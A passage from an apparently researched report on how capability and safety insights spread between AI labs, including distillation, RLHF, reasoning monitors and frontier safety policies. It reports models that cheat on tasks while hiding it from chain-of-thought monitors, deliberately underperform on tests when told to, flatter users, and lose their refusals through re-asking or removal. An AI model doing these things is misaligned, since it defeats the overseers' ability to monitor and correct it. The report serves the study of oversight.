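The measured lag also depends on the starting date. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so a lag counted from the release leaves out seven months in which the insights behind the model may have leaked.

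### How much of a lead comes from secrets?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what labs know from how much computing power they use. They gathered data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training computation and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

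log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. Each term after the constant stands for one possible source of performance:

- The computation term measures scale. Ten times as much computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a model from 50 per cent to about 69.
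- The period effect measures shared progress, meaning what models in general gained from one period to the next at the same scale.
- The developer effect is the "secret sauce". It measures how much better one company's models do than those of small developers with the same computation, in the same period.
- The remainder covers whatever is particular to a single model.

A developer in 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much computation to get the same score as a developer in the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025. This factor is ten raised to the power of 0.69, the effect for that period, divided by 0.79. By the same conversion, DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

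At the frontier, however, scale had a much larger effect than all of this. The best score in the data rose from 30 per cent (Llama 2 70B) to 85 per cent (GPT-4.5), while training computation grew almost 5,000-fold.

| Source of the improvement at the frontier | Change in log-odds |
|---|---:|
| Scale | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

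Greater scale alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to scale. Other factors mattered more for the smallest model that could reach a modest score. By the end of the period, the best-known developers needed a fiftieth as much computation to reach that score as at the start, and shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to the reduction.

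If this is right, a rival with enough chips can come close to the leader without learning most of its secrets, so a fast catch-up at the frontier would be weak evidence that secrets leak. Secrets matter more to a developer trying to do a lot with few chips. Here, Mertens and colleagues suspect that technology spreads more slowly than people often assume, because some companies stay more efficient than others.

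The estimates are least certain for the companies whose secrets would matter most. OpenAI's estimated developer effect is roughly a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the margin of error is so wide that the true advantage could be zero. Anthropic's and xAI's true advantages could also be zero. OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation it used for GPT-4.5, so the study relies on an outside estimate. Excluding all models with such estimates didn't change the general pattern.

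A developer effect can also include good data, skilled engineers or access to a stronger model to learn from, as well as secret techniques. The study doesn't measure how quickly insights spread. If one lab kept a technique to itself for six months and everyone used it afterwards, part of the benefit would show up as shared progress and part in the remainder. Models from the same company also differed widely, with those at the 90th percentile using computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of these models had different purposes, but the gap suggests that a company's know-how doesn't guarantee that it can repeat its best result.

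The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, for which training computation is only part of the cost. The main results come from one benchmark, on which the gain from shared progress was 7.5-fold. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gain was 11-fold, and scale accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance.

### The spread of reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best recent example of an insight that clearly reached rival labs. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw a possible breakthrough in an internal project called Q*, which could solve simple math problems. OpenAI had also published research on rewarding a model for each correct step in its reasoning. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing work on letting models compute for longer before they answer.

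OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that results improved with more training and with more time to think. Although OpenAI didn't publish the details of its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, rivals released similar models within months.

| Release | Model | Days after o1-preview | What the developer disclosed |
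|---|---|---:|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | Scores and visible reasoning |
| 19 December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | Visible reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | Weights and a detailed paper on the method |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI Grok 3 | 158 | Scores, but no recipe |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | Visible reasoning, but no recipe |
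| 5 March 2025 | Alibaba QwQ-32B | 174 | Weights and a short outline of the method |

DeepSeek's January paper probably did more than o1 to spread the method. It described how to reward a model for right answers to problems that a computer can check, and listed approaches that had failed so other labs could avoid them. From then on, a lab with no contacts at OpenAI could start from published instructions. But Google and DeepSeek had already shown working models by then, so they didn't get the method from the paper.

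Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the rumour is true, replication took far less time than adoption in a product, which took five and a half months. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview on their benchmarks, which an updated DeepSeek-R1 did in May 2025. Each figure would be almost ten months longer if counted from the Reuters story instead of from o1-preview.

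Nobody outside these labs can tell how much they learned from OpenAI and how much they were about to discover anyway. A lab already working on the problem might have needed only the news that the approach worked at scale to reproduce the result.

Something similar happened in biology with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. For months the public knew only the broad outlines of its design, but from these a small academic team built a close competitor, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and the two papers came out on the same day.

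### Three ways to catch up

Epoch AI asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up by using it better. Gaps this large exist. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab with so much less computing power could invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

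Epoch AI doubts that smaller labs have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of computing power does push researchers to find clever ways to use less of it, and DeepSeek has found several. But testing a new method takes a lot of computing power, and some methods, including the transformer, help more at larger training scales. The leading labs can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

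Replication saves a lab from paying for the leader's failed experiments, and it can be fast, as rivals' follow-up to o1 shows. But the leaders also read the smaller labs' papers and hire their staff, and a trick that both sides use doesn't help a smaller lab catch up with a rival that has ten times the chips. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate, as a rough guide, that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when firms with similar technology spend 10 per cent more on research. A gain of that size is useful to the firm, but far too small to make up for having a tenth of the chips.

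Training on a rival's outputs looks the most promising of the three. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that without it, a lab would need several times as much computing power to get the same results, though probably not ten times as much. A lab that cares only about a narrow skill can save much more computing power.

### What distillation passes on

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to every possible next word. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities, so rivals use a simpler version. They send the teacher many questions, collect its answers, discard the bad ones and train their own model on the rest. Whether this is lawful depends largely on contracts and terms of service.

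DeepSeek openly used about 800,000 examples from its own model, DeepSeek-R1, to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The smaller models came much closer to R1 in mathematics than in science. On a mathematics test where R1 scored 97 per cent, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 and one with 1.5 billion scored 84. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 72 per cent and the same two models scored 62 and 34.

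Those 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models without permission. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's alleged 10 million exchanges with Claude could have yielded around 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as the 800,000 examples.

Distillation transfers a capability without the insight that produced it. The student model's developer gets examples of good reasoning but isn't told how the teacher model learned to reason. Epoch AI, drawing on the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects that a lab will still need large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to make a model reason well across many settings. Leading labs can also block distillation by keeping their strongest models private. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*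 suggests that distillation may be why Moonshot's model falls so far short on the hardest cyber tasks.

Safeguards don't seem to spread reliably along with capabilities. AISI met little resistance when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model refused a few cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI compared it with, although it may resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 also helped with attacks.

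The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* overstates the contrast, since open-weight models are still months behind on capability. These tests also don't trace where a model's skills came from, so they can't show that distillation caused the difference. But the difference is unsurprising given how distillation works. A lab that wants to improve its model's programming asks the teacher model programming questions, and few of the answers will be refusals. Much of a closed model's protection also comes from outside the model, through filters, monitoring and the power to ban users. Collecting the model's answers doesn't reproduce these safeguards, and they can't protect a model that anyone can download. Even trained refusals are often easy to remove from an open-weight model.

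### Are labs keeping secrets for longer?

The data conflict on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's measure of the overall gap grew from three months to four, but the two periods differ greatly in length, and a month is small compared with the difference between its generous and strict tests. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues also found that open-weight models were catching up faster. These models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model but only about five to six months to match the models that began the current era of AI agents. Those comparisons depend on a subjective choice of models and tests.

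This evidence covers only released models, and the strongest sign that secrets can last longer comes from unreleased ones. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured it on its own code. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as training grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

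One natural reading is that OpenAI found important new methods and kept them quiet for most of a year. Better data or a much larger increase in computing power than usual could also explain the improvement. The measure covers only one company's code, so the improvement on other text might be smaller. A loss curve also can't show whether Anthropic or Google found the same methods, since neither has to publish its own.

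The released models show little sign that any such secret has given OpenAI a lead its rivals can't match. Anthropic tied with OpenAI for the top ECI score in October 2026, about nine months into the acceleration. Anthropic may have similar methods or may compensate with other improvements, or OpenAI's best pretraining work may not have reached its products yet.

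## How quickly do technical safety methods reach rival labs?

OpenAI hasn't published the details of its 2026 pretraining changes. Labs tend to be more open about safety methods and often describe them in enough detail to copy, but they seldom list every safety method used in a particular model. Outsiders can therefore tell when a lab published a method, and can often find someone who reproduced it, but may still not know whether a rival uses it.

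### Six methods and their dates

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The first model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the second model scores highly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI needs fewer human judgements. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and a model also does much of the comparing. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, designed for reasoning models, teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trains it to work out how they apply before it answers.

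The other three methods can leave the main model unchanged. Classifiers against biological weapons are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous help. A reasoning monitor checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and flags signs of planned cheating or deception. Petri is an auditing tool whose code Anthropic released. One model plays the user and invents awkward situations for the model under test, such as a job at a company that is hiding a crime. Another model scores the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour.

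The table gives the earliest clear public date for each stage, with the months since first publication in brackets. "Use" means use in a model that people outside the lab could try. Where a cell reads "not established", the lab may well use the method without having said so.

| Method | First publication | Independent replication | Use by a second lab | Use by a third lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | April 2018, a lone programmer (10) | March 2023, Anthropic's Claude (69) | March 2023, Baidu's Ernie Bot (69) |
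| Constitutional training | December 2022, Anthropic | September 2023, Google, in part (9) | December 2023, Google's Gemini (12) | December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 (24) |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024, OpenAI | April 2025, a university team, in part (3) | Not established | Not established |
| Biological-weapons classifiers | January 2025, Anthropic | Not established | April 2025, OpenAI's o3 (under 3) | August 2025, xAI's Grok 4 (7) |
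| Reasoning monitors | March 2025, OpenAI | July 2025, Google DeepMind (4) | Not established | Not established |
| Petri | October 2025, Anthropic | Not needed, since the code is public | Not established | Not established |

Several of these dates mark only partial or uncertain adoption. Google's 2023 study replaced human comparisons with a model's but left out the rest of Anthropic's method, and Google described Gemini's recipe as only loosely inspired by Constitutional AI. The DeepSeek-V3 report also cites Constitutional AI but credits it with better scores on open-ended questions, so DeepSeek seems to have taken the technique without its original purpose. OpenAI doesn't appear in that row, although its March 2023 GPT-4 report, published three months after Anthropic's paper, described similar rewards based on written rules. OpenAI may have developed them independently.

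The classifier dates probably don't measure diffusion. OpenAI's biology monitor for o3 is a reasoning model that checks conversations against a written policy, a different design from Anthropic's. OpenAI also deployed its monitor before Anthropic first built its classifiers into a major release, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The two labs were most likely working on the same problem at the same time.

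### How RLHF became standard

The 2017 paper, by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, was about goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. One was a backflip by a simulated robot, which learned it from about 900 human comparisons. The method assumes that every piece of behaviour has a hidden score, and that people usually choose the one with the higher score:

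probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 73 per cent if A scores one point more. Training adjusts the scoring model until its predictions fit the choices people made. When OpenAI moved on to language models, it subtracted a penalty from the score if the language model drifted too far from its original way of writing. Without the penalty, the language model might produce strange text that the scoring model overrated.

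A published method can still be hard to reproduce. Matthew Rahtz, the lone programmer in the table, reported that reproducing one took him about eight months as a side project.

OpenAI showed the commercial value of RLHF in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the largest version took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. The tuned models did slightly worse on some standard tests, which was a real safety tax, but OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training, after which the method's benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks.

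OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, Baidu announced Ernie Bot the same week, and in July 2023 Meta published a long account of how it had used RLHF for Llama 2. A second lab therefore used RLHF in a product 69 months after the 2017 paper, about 14 months after InstructGPT, and three and a half months after ChatGPT.

Anthropic knew the method before ChatGPT launched, though ChatGPT's success may explain when rivals launched their chatbots. Anthropic had described its own RLHF assistant in April 2022, and its founders included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper. Most of the 69 months therefore had little to do with slow learning. In 2017 no language model was good enough to make a useful assistant, and until InstructGPT there was little evidence that customers would want one tuned this way.

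Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describe RLHF as a safety technique that also made models more helpful. They judge it reasonably effective at stopping chatbots from being offensive. People still disagree about whether RLHF counts as a safety success, and some critics argue that it sped up the race to build stronger language models by helping make them profitable products.

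Christiano answered them in a 2023 review, which *On closed-door AI safety research* recommends for explaining how hard such effects are to judge. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' income, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it anyway. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were, leading to a more sudden jump later. ChatGPT's popularity makes his point about income harder to accept, although nobody knows how well a chatbot trained only by imitation would have sold.

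Another objection is that RLHF rewards answers that people like, which aren't always true or good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Delaney and colleagues point to a longer-term weakness, which is that people can't give reliable feedback on work they don't understand.

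RLHF spread to nearly every major lab, but the labs that adopted it didn't necessarily adopt its safety aim. A lab can use the same procedure to make a model honest, polite or merely pleasant. If RLHF still counts as a safety insight, it is the best example of one spreading between labs.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A capability insight made reasoning monitors possible. When labs trained models to reason at length before answering, the models also produced a written record, called a chain of thought, that another model could check. Any rival that copied reasoning models got this record too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI finds that developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another's actions,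 its reasoning or both.

But a lab can easily make a model's written reasoning unreliable. In its March 2025 paper, OpenAI used a monitor to catch a model cheating on programming tasks, often because the model had written down its plan to cheat. When the researchers tried penalizing the model for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing about it. The lesson for other labs was to avoid rewarding or penalizing the reasoning during training, however bad it looked.

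In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, which they described as a promising but fragile safeguard. The paper has 41 authors, including eleven from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon, but none from xAI, Mistral or a Chinese lab. The paper shows that senior researchers at several rival labs knew of the insight and agreed with it, although their employers took on no obligation.

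OpenAI has since done the most public work on the problem. In March 2026, it still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitoring tests, along with scoring code, so rivals could run the same tests (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

The results got worse in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, it succeeded. In the system card, the report published with a new model, OpenAI also reported how often models followed instructions about the form of their own reasoning. For reasoning passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol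 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. A model with this much control might be able to leave whatever a monitor is looking for out of its reasoning.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent text, and judged it better behaved than Sol overall. The company extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. It promised in the system card not to accept further decline past a certain limit, which it didn't specify, unless it had new ways to show that its models were well aligned.

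OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mostly to models becoming more capable. According to its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they do write. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve, even though it treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that its work is safe.

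Some changes to a model's design could make its reasoning much harder to monitor. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times before writing the next word, so it can do more reasoning without writing it out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper. He has reason to worry about rivals, because a lab that hears of a technique that improves its models has a commercial motive to copy it, which is stronger than any motive to copy OpenAI's restraint.

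Anthropic has treated readable reasoning as less important. Its researchers reported in April 2025 that reasoning models often fail to mention what influenced them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint it had been given, it acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also accidentally trained against its models' reasoning, which OpenAI had warned against. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article from Redwood Research, reports that the system judging Claude Mythos Preview during training could see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of episodes. This was at least the second such incident.

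Redwood Research doesn't regard these incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic relied little on reasoning monitors when it assessed its models' risks. Redwood contrasted the incidents with OpenAI's apparent success in avoiding the same error, but OpenAI later discovered that its own graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs. OpenAI argued that this had done no damage. Both labs had known for months why graders shouldn't see the reasoning, but they failed to ensure that no part of a huge training system exposed it by accident.

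Google DeepMind has contributed mostly research. Its July 2025 study found that models struggled to evade a monitor when a task was too hard to do without reasoning in writing. In 2026 it proposed opaque serial depth, an estimate of how many reasoning steps a model can do in sequence without writing them down. Redwood Research has turned this measure into a more specific procedure and proposed that labs publish externally verified figures for their models.

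Labs still disclose too little for outsiders to compare them properly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it reflects what the model is really doing, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor detect it. An audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends that labs make it a norm to publish their monitoring tests.

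Labs might also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for informative reasoning had this effect, including in models whose reasoning had already become less useful. Nobody yet knows whether the gain would survive further training or a model's deliberate attempts to evade the monitor. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests a different approach to neuralese, a nickname for reasoning that people can't read. Labs would agree to use a model internally only if a monitor reliably catches it attempting sophisticated sabotage. Each lab could choose how to meet that standard, whether with readable reasoning or with tools that inspect the model's internal activity.

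Reasoning monitors therefore don't fit neatly into the three stages. A lab that has learned RLHF can keep using it, but a lab that adopts a reasoning monitor may find a year later that its new model produces much less reasoning for the monitor to read.

### Does a better product mean faster adoption?

A lab should adopt a safety method sooner if it also makes the product better or cheaper. RLHF did this, and constitutional training saves money on human raters. Deliberative alignment probably improves the product too, since OpenAI reported that it reduced mistaken refusals as well as harmful answers. The other three methods mainly cost money. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run a model and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Reasoning monitors use computing power and Petri takes staff time, although both can reveal faults that would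 annoy customers.

The table doesn't support the prediction. It dates adoption by a second lab for only three methods, and the quickest to spread were the biological-weapons classifiers, which offer customers almost nothing. But the classifiers would come first one time in three by chance alone.

Finding the missing dates for all six methods would not help much. Even if the three that improve the product had all spread faster than the three that don't, chance alone would produce this result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six come first. Real data would almost certainly be less clear-cut. The methods' speeds are also hard to compare because they come from different periods. In 2017 hardly any lab could have built a chatbot with RLHF, but by 2025 several had models that their own tests suggested might help someone make a biological weapon.

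That shared danger is the most likely reason the classifiers appeared so close together. Several labs had policies that required protection once a model became this dangerous, and a disaster would have ruined any of them. A costly method can evidently spread fast when labs fear the consequences of going without it. That fear encourages adoption as a fine would in the earlier example.

In January 2026 Anthropic described new classifiers that needed about a fortieth of the computation of a comparable earlier design. If rivals adopt this version faster than the original, that would be better evidence that computing requirements affect adoption than a comparison between two unrelated methods.

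The labs' published research gives the prediction some indirect support. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better ways of using human feedback, the topic closest to the product, accounted for 39 per cent. But research on how models work internally, which had much less obvious commercial value, came second with 24 per cent. The three labs published nothing in that period on controlling models that might be working against their developers. Reasoning monitors are a form of such control, and they were common practice at labs by December 2026, little over two years later.

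*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that labs also have reason to guard methods that improve the product, such as ones that stop a model from gaming its training rewards. A table that measures delays from publication would leave out any time a lab spent holding a method back.

### Labs with small safety teams

The theory of absorptive capacity suggests that labs with few safety researchers will fall behind on safety methods. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because labs rarely say how many people work on safety, but it suggests that a small team is enough for some methods.

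xAI's report on Grok 4 describes filters that screen requests about biological and chemical weapons, seven months after Anthropic's classifier paper. DeepSeek, in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, describes a filter for its own service that first looks for risky keywords and then asks a model to review the conversation. Neither lab had a reputation for safety research. The university team that partly reproduced deliberative alignment used only 1,000 training examples. Its method, STAR-1, improved safety scores by 40 per cent on average, while reasoning scores fell by about 1 per cent.

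A few engineers can add these methods to a finished model. Adopting them doesn't show that a lab will notice when something else goes wrong. In July 2025 xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI blamed on a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions the episode as one that other labs' safety research might have prevented. But xAI seems to have lacked a check on changes before they reached the public. It almost certainly had a method for stopping a chatbot from praising Hitler, because RLHF and refusal training had been public for years.

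DeepSeek's filter doesn't come with the downloadable model, which is a different weakness. AISI found weak refusals in other open-weight models, which suggests that this omission matters more than whether the developer has read the latest safety papers.

### Where the delay arises

OpenAI's o1 allows an unusually fair comparison because the same lab developed a capability insight and a safety insight for it at nearly the same time. OpenAI kept secret how it got o1 to reason, but in December 2024 it published a paper on deliberative alignment, the method it had used to make the model safer, so rivals had a better description of the safety insight than of the capability insight.

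Rival labs released reasoning models within about two to six months of o1-preview, but there is no clear date for any rival's use of deliberative alignment. Disclosure can't explain this difference, because OpenAI disclosed more about deliberative alignment than about how it trained o1-preview. Difficulty of replication probably can't explain it either, since a university team with far fewer resources than a frontier lab reproduced part of deliberative alignment in just over three months. The remaining explanations are that rivals chose other methods or that they used deliberative alignment without saying so.

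Part of the apparent delay in adopting safety methods could be because outsiders can't detect them as easily as new capabilities. A lab that has built a reasoning model advertises it, and anyone can see the model reason. A model trained to consider safety rules may look much like one that learned to refuse in some other way.

The other methods fit this pattern loosely. Where the table gives a replication date, outsiders took three to ten months to replicate the method, and frontier labs could presumably have done it faster. Most estimates of how long rivals take to match a leading model's scores are similar, at three to eight months, although those scores measure finished models, not replication. Adoption times vary much more, from under three months for classifiers to 69 months for RLHF. They seem to depend more on when a lab comes to need a method than on how long the method takes to learn.

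### Do safety results have to wait for capability?

People at the leading labs have argued that safety research depends on having the most capable models. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same year that OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models. If they are right, safety results should follow soon after each advance in capability and come mostly from the leading labs.

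Critics think researchers can do most safety work with older models, or with none. Some of them, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, also believe capability is far ahead of safety. On this view, a safety result could come years after the model that made it possible, whenever somebody has the idea and the time, so labs would have no good reason to build stronger models for safety research.

Some of the six methods appeared soon after the models that made them possible, while others took much longer. OpenAI published deliberative alignment 99 days after it released o1-preview, and its paper on reasoning monitors less than three months after that. Neither method would have made much sense without reasoning models. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that a large language model could follow written instructions to some extent, but Anthropic didn't publish its paper on constitutional training until the end of 2022.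 RLHF, by contrast, existed for years before language models were good enough to make it valuable.

A safety method's dependence on capability affects rivals most when they try to replicate it. If the method works only on advanced models, most people outside the lab that developed it can't test it until they can get a comparable model. Researchers outside the leading labs could read OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, but they had no such model to try it on until DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with visible reasoning, in January 2025. That release allowed the university team to work on the method, and STAR-1 appeared 72 days later.

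## How have safety policies and routines spread?

Safety policies are easier to trace from lab to lab than technical methods, because each lab publishes its policy under its own name, with a date. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether the lab's staff follow the policy.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, taking up an idea that METR had introduced the same year. Anthropic (2026) describes the core of the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

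OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish policies of this kind before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025.

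| Date | Companies publishing their first policy |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (as a draft) |
| Early 2025 | NVIDIA |

Half of the twelve safety policies on METR's list appeared in the month of the Seoul commitments' deadline, so the commitments probably did more than any lab's example to spread the practice beyond the first few companies. Some companies signed but published no such policy. Twenty had signed, so at least eight signatories are missing from METR's list, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, and the list includes no Chinese lab.

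### What the policies share, and where they differ

METR looked for nine components in each policy.

| Component | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---:|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
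| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine. Cohere's contains four.

Promising to revise a policy or naming somebody to oversee it takes very little effort, and every lab on the list has done so. Halting development could set a lab back months, and a third of the policies give no conditions for it. Securing model weights is also expensive, yet it appears in 11 policies, presumably because the weights are a lab's most valuable property. This pattern is consistent with labs adopting the measures that benefit them, though METR counted only whether a policy mentions a component, however vaguely.

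Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 and Amazon describe the danger of biological weapons in nearly the same terms. Each sets a threshold at a model that could help a person with little specialist training make such a weapon. xAI instead sets pass marks for its models' behaviour. It accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie.

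The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, such as internet search. If existing tools include other companies' models, an Amazon model could stop counting as dangerous once a rival released an equally dangerous one.

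Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are further apart. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, observed or expected, that plausibly comes from automated research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical, its highest risk level, is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubling of the pace at OpenAI would fall well short of that. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a November 2026 prospectus filing that it had met its own threshold, judging by what it expected from future models.

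The policies are not steadily converging either. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy five months later.

### Copying the document and copying the routine

A lab can quickly copy a rival's thresholds. To act on them, it needs the authority to delay a launch, people who can test for dangerous abilities, computing power to run the tests, and safeguards that are ready when a model reaches the threshold. A lab that publishes a policy without these has not adopted the practices the policy describes.

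At least two labs have changed what they did because of their policies. Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to develop its weapons classifiers and to switch them on for Claude Opus 4, although its tests hadn't settled whether that model was over the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed a model at that level for the first time because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. It also required stronger safeguards for the model's release.

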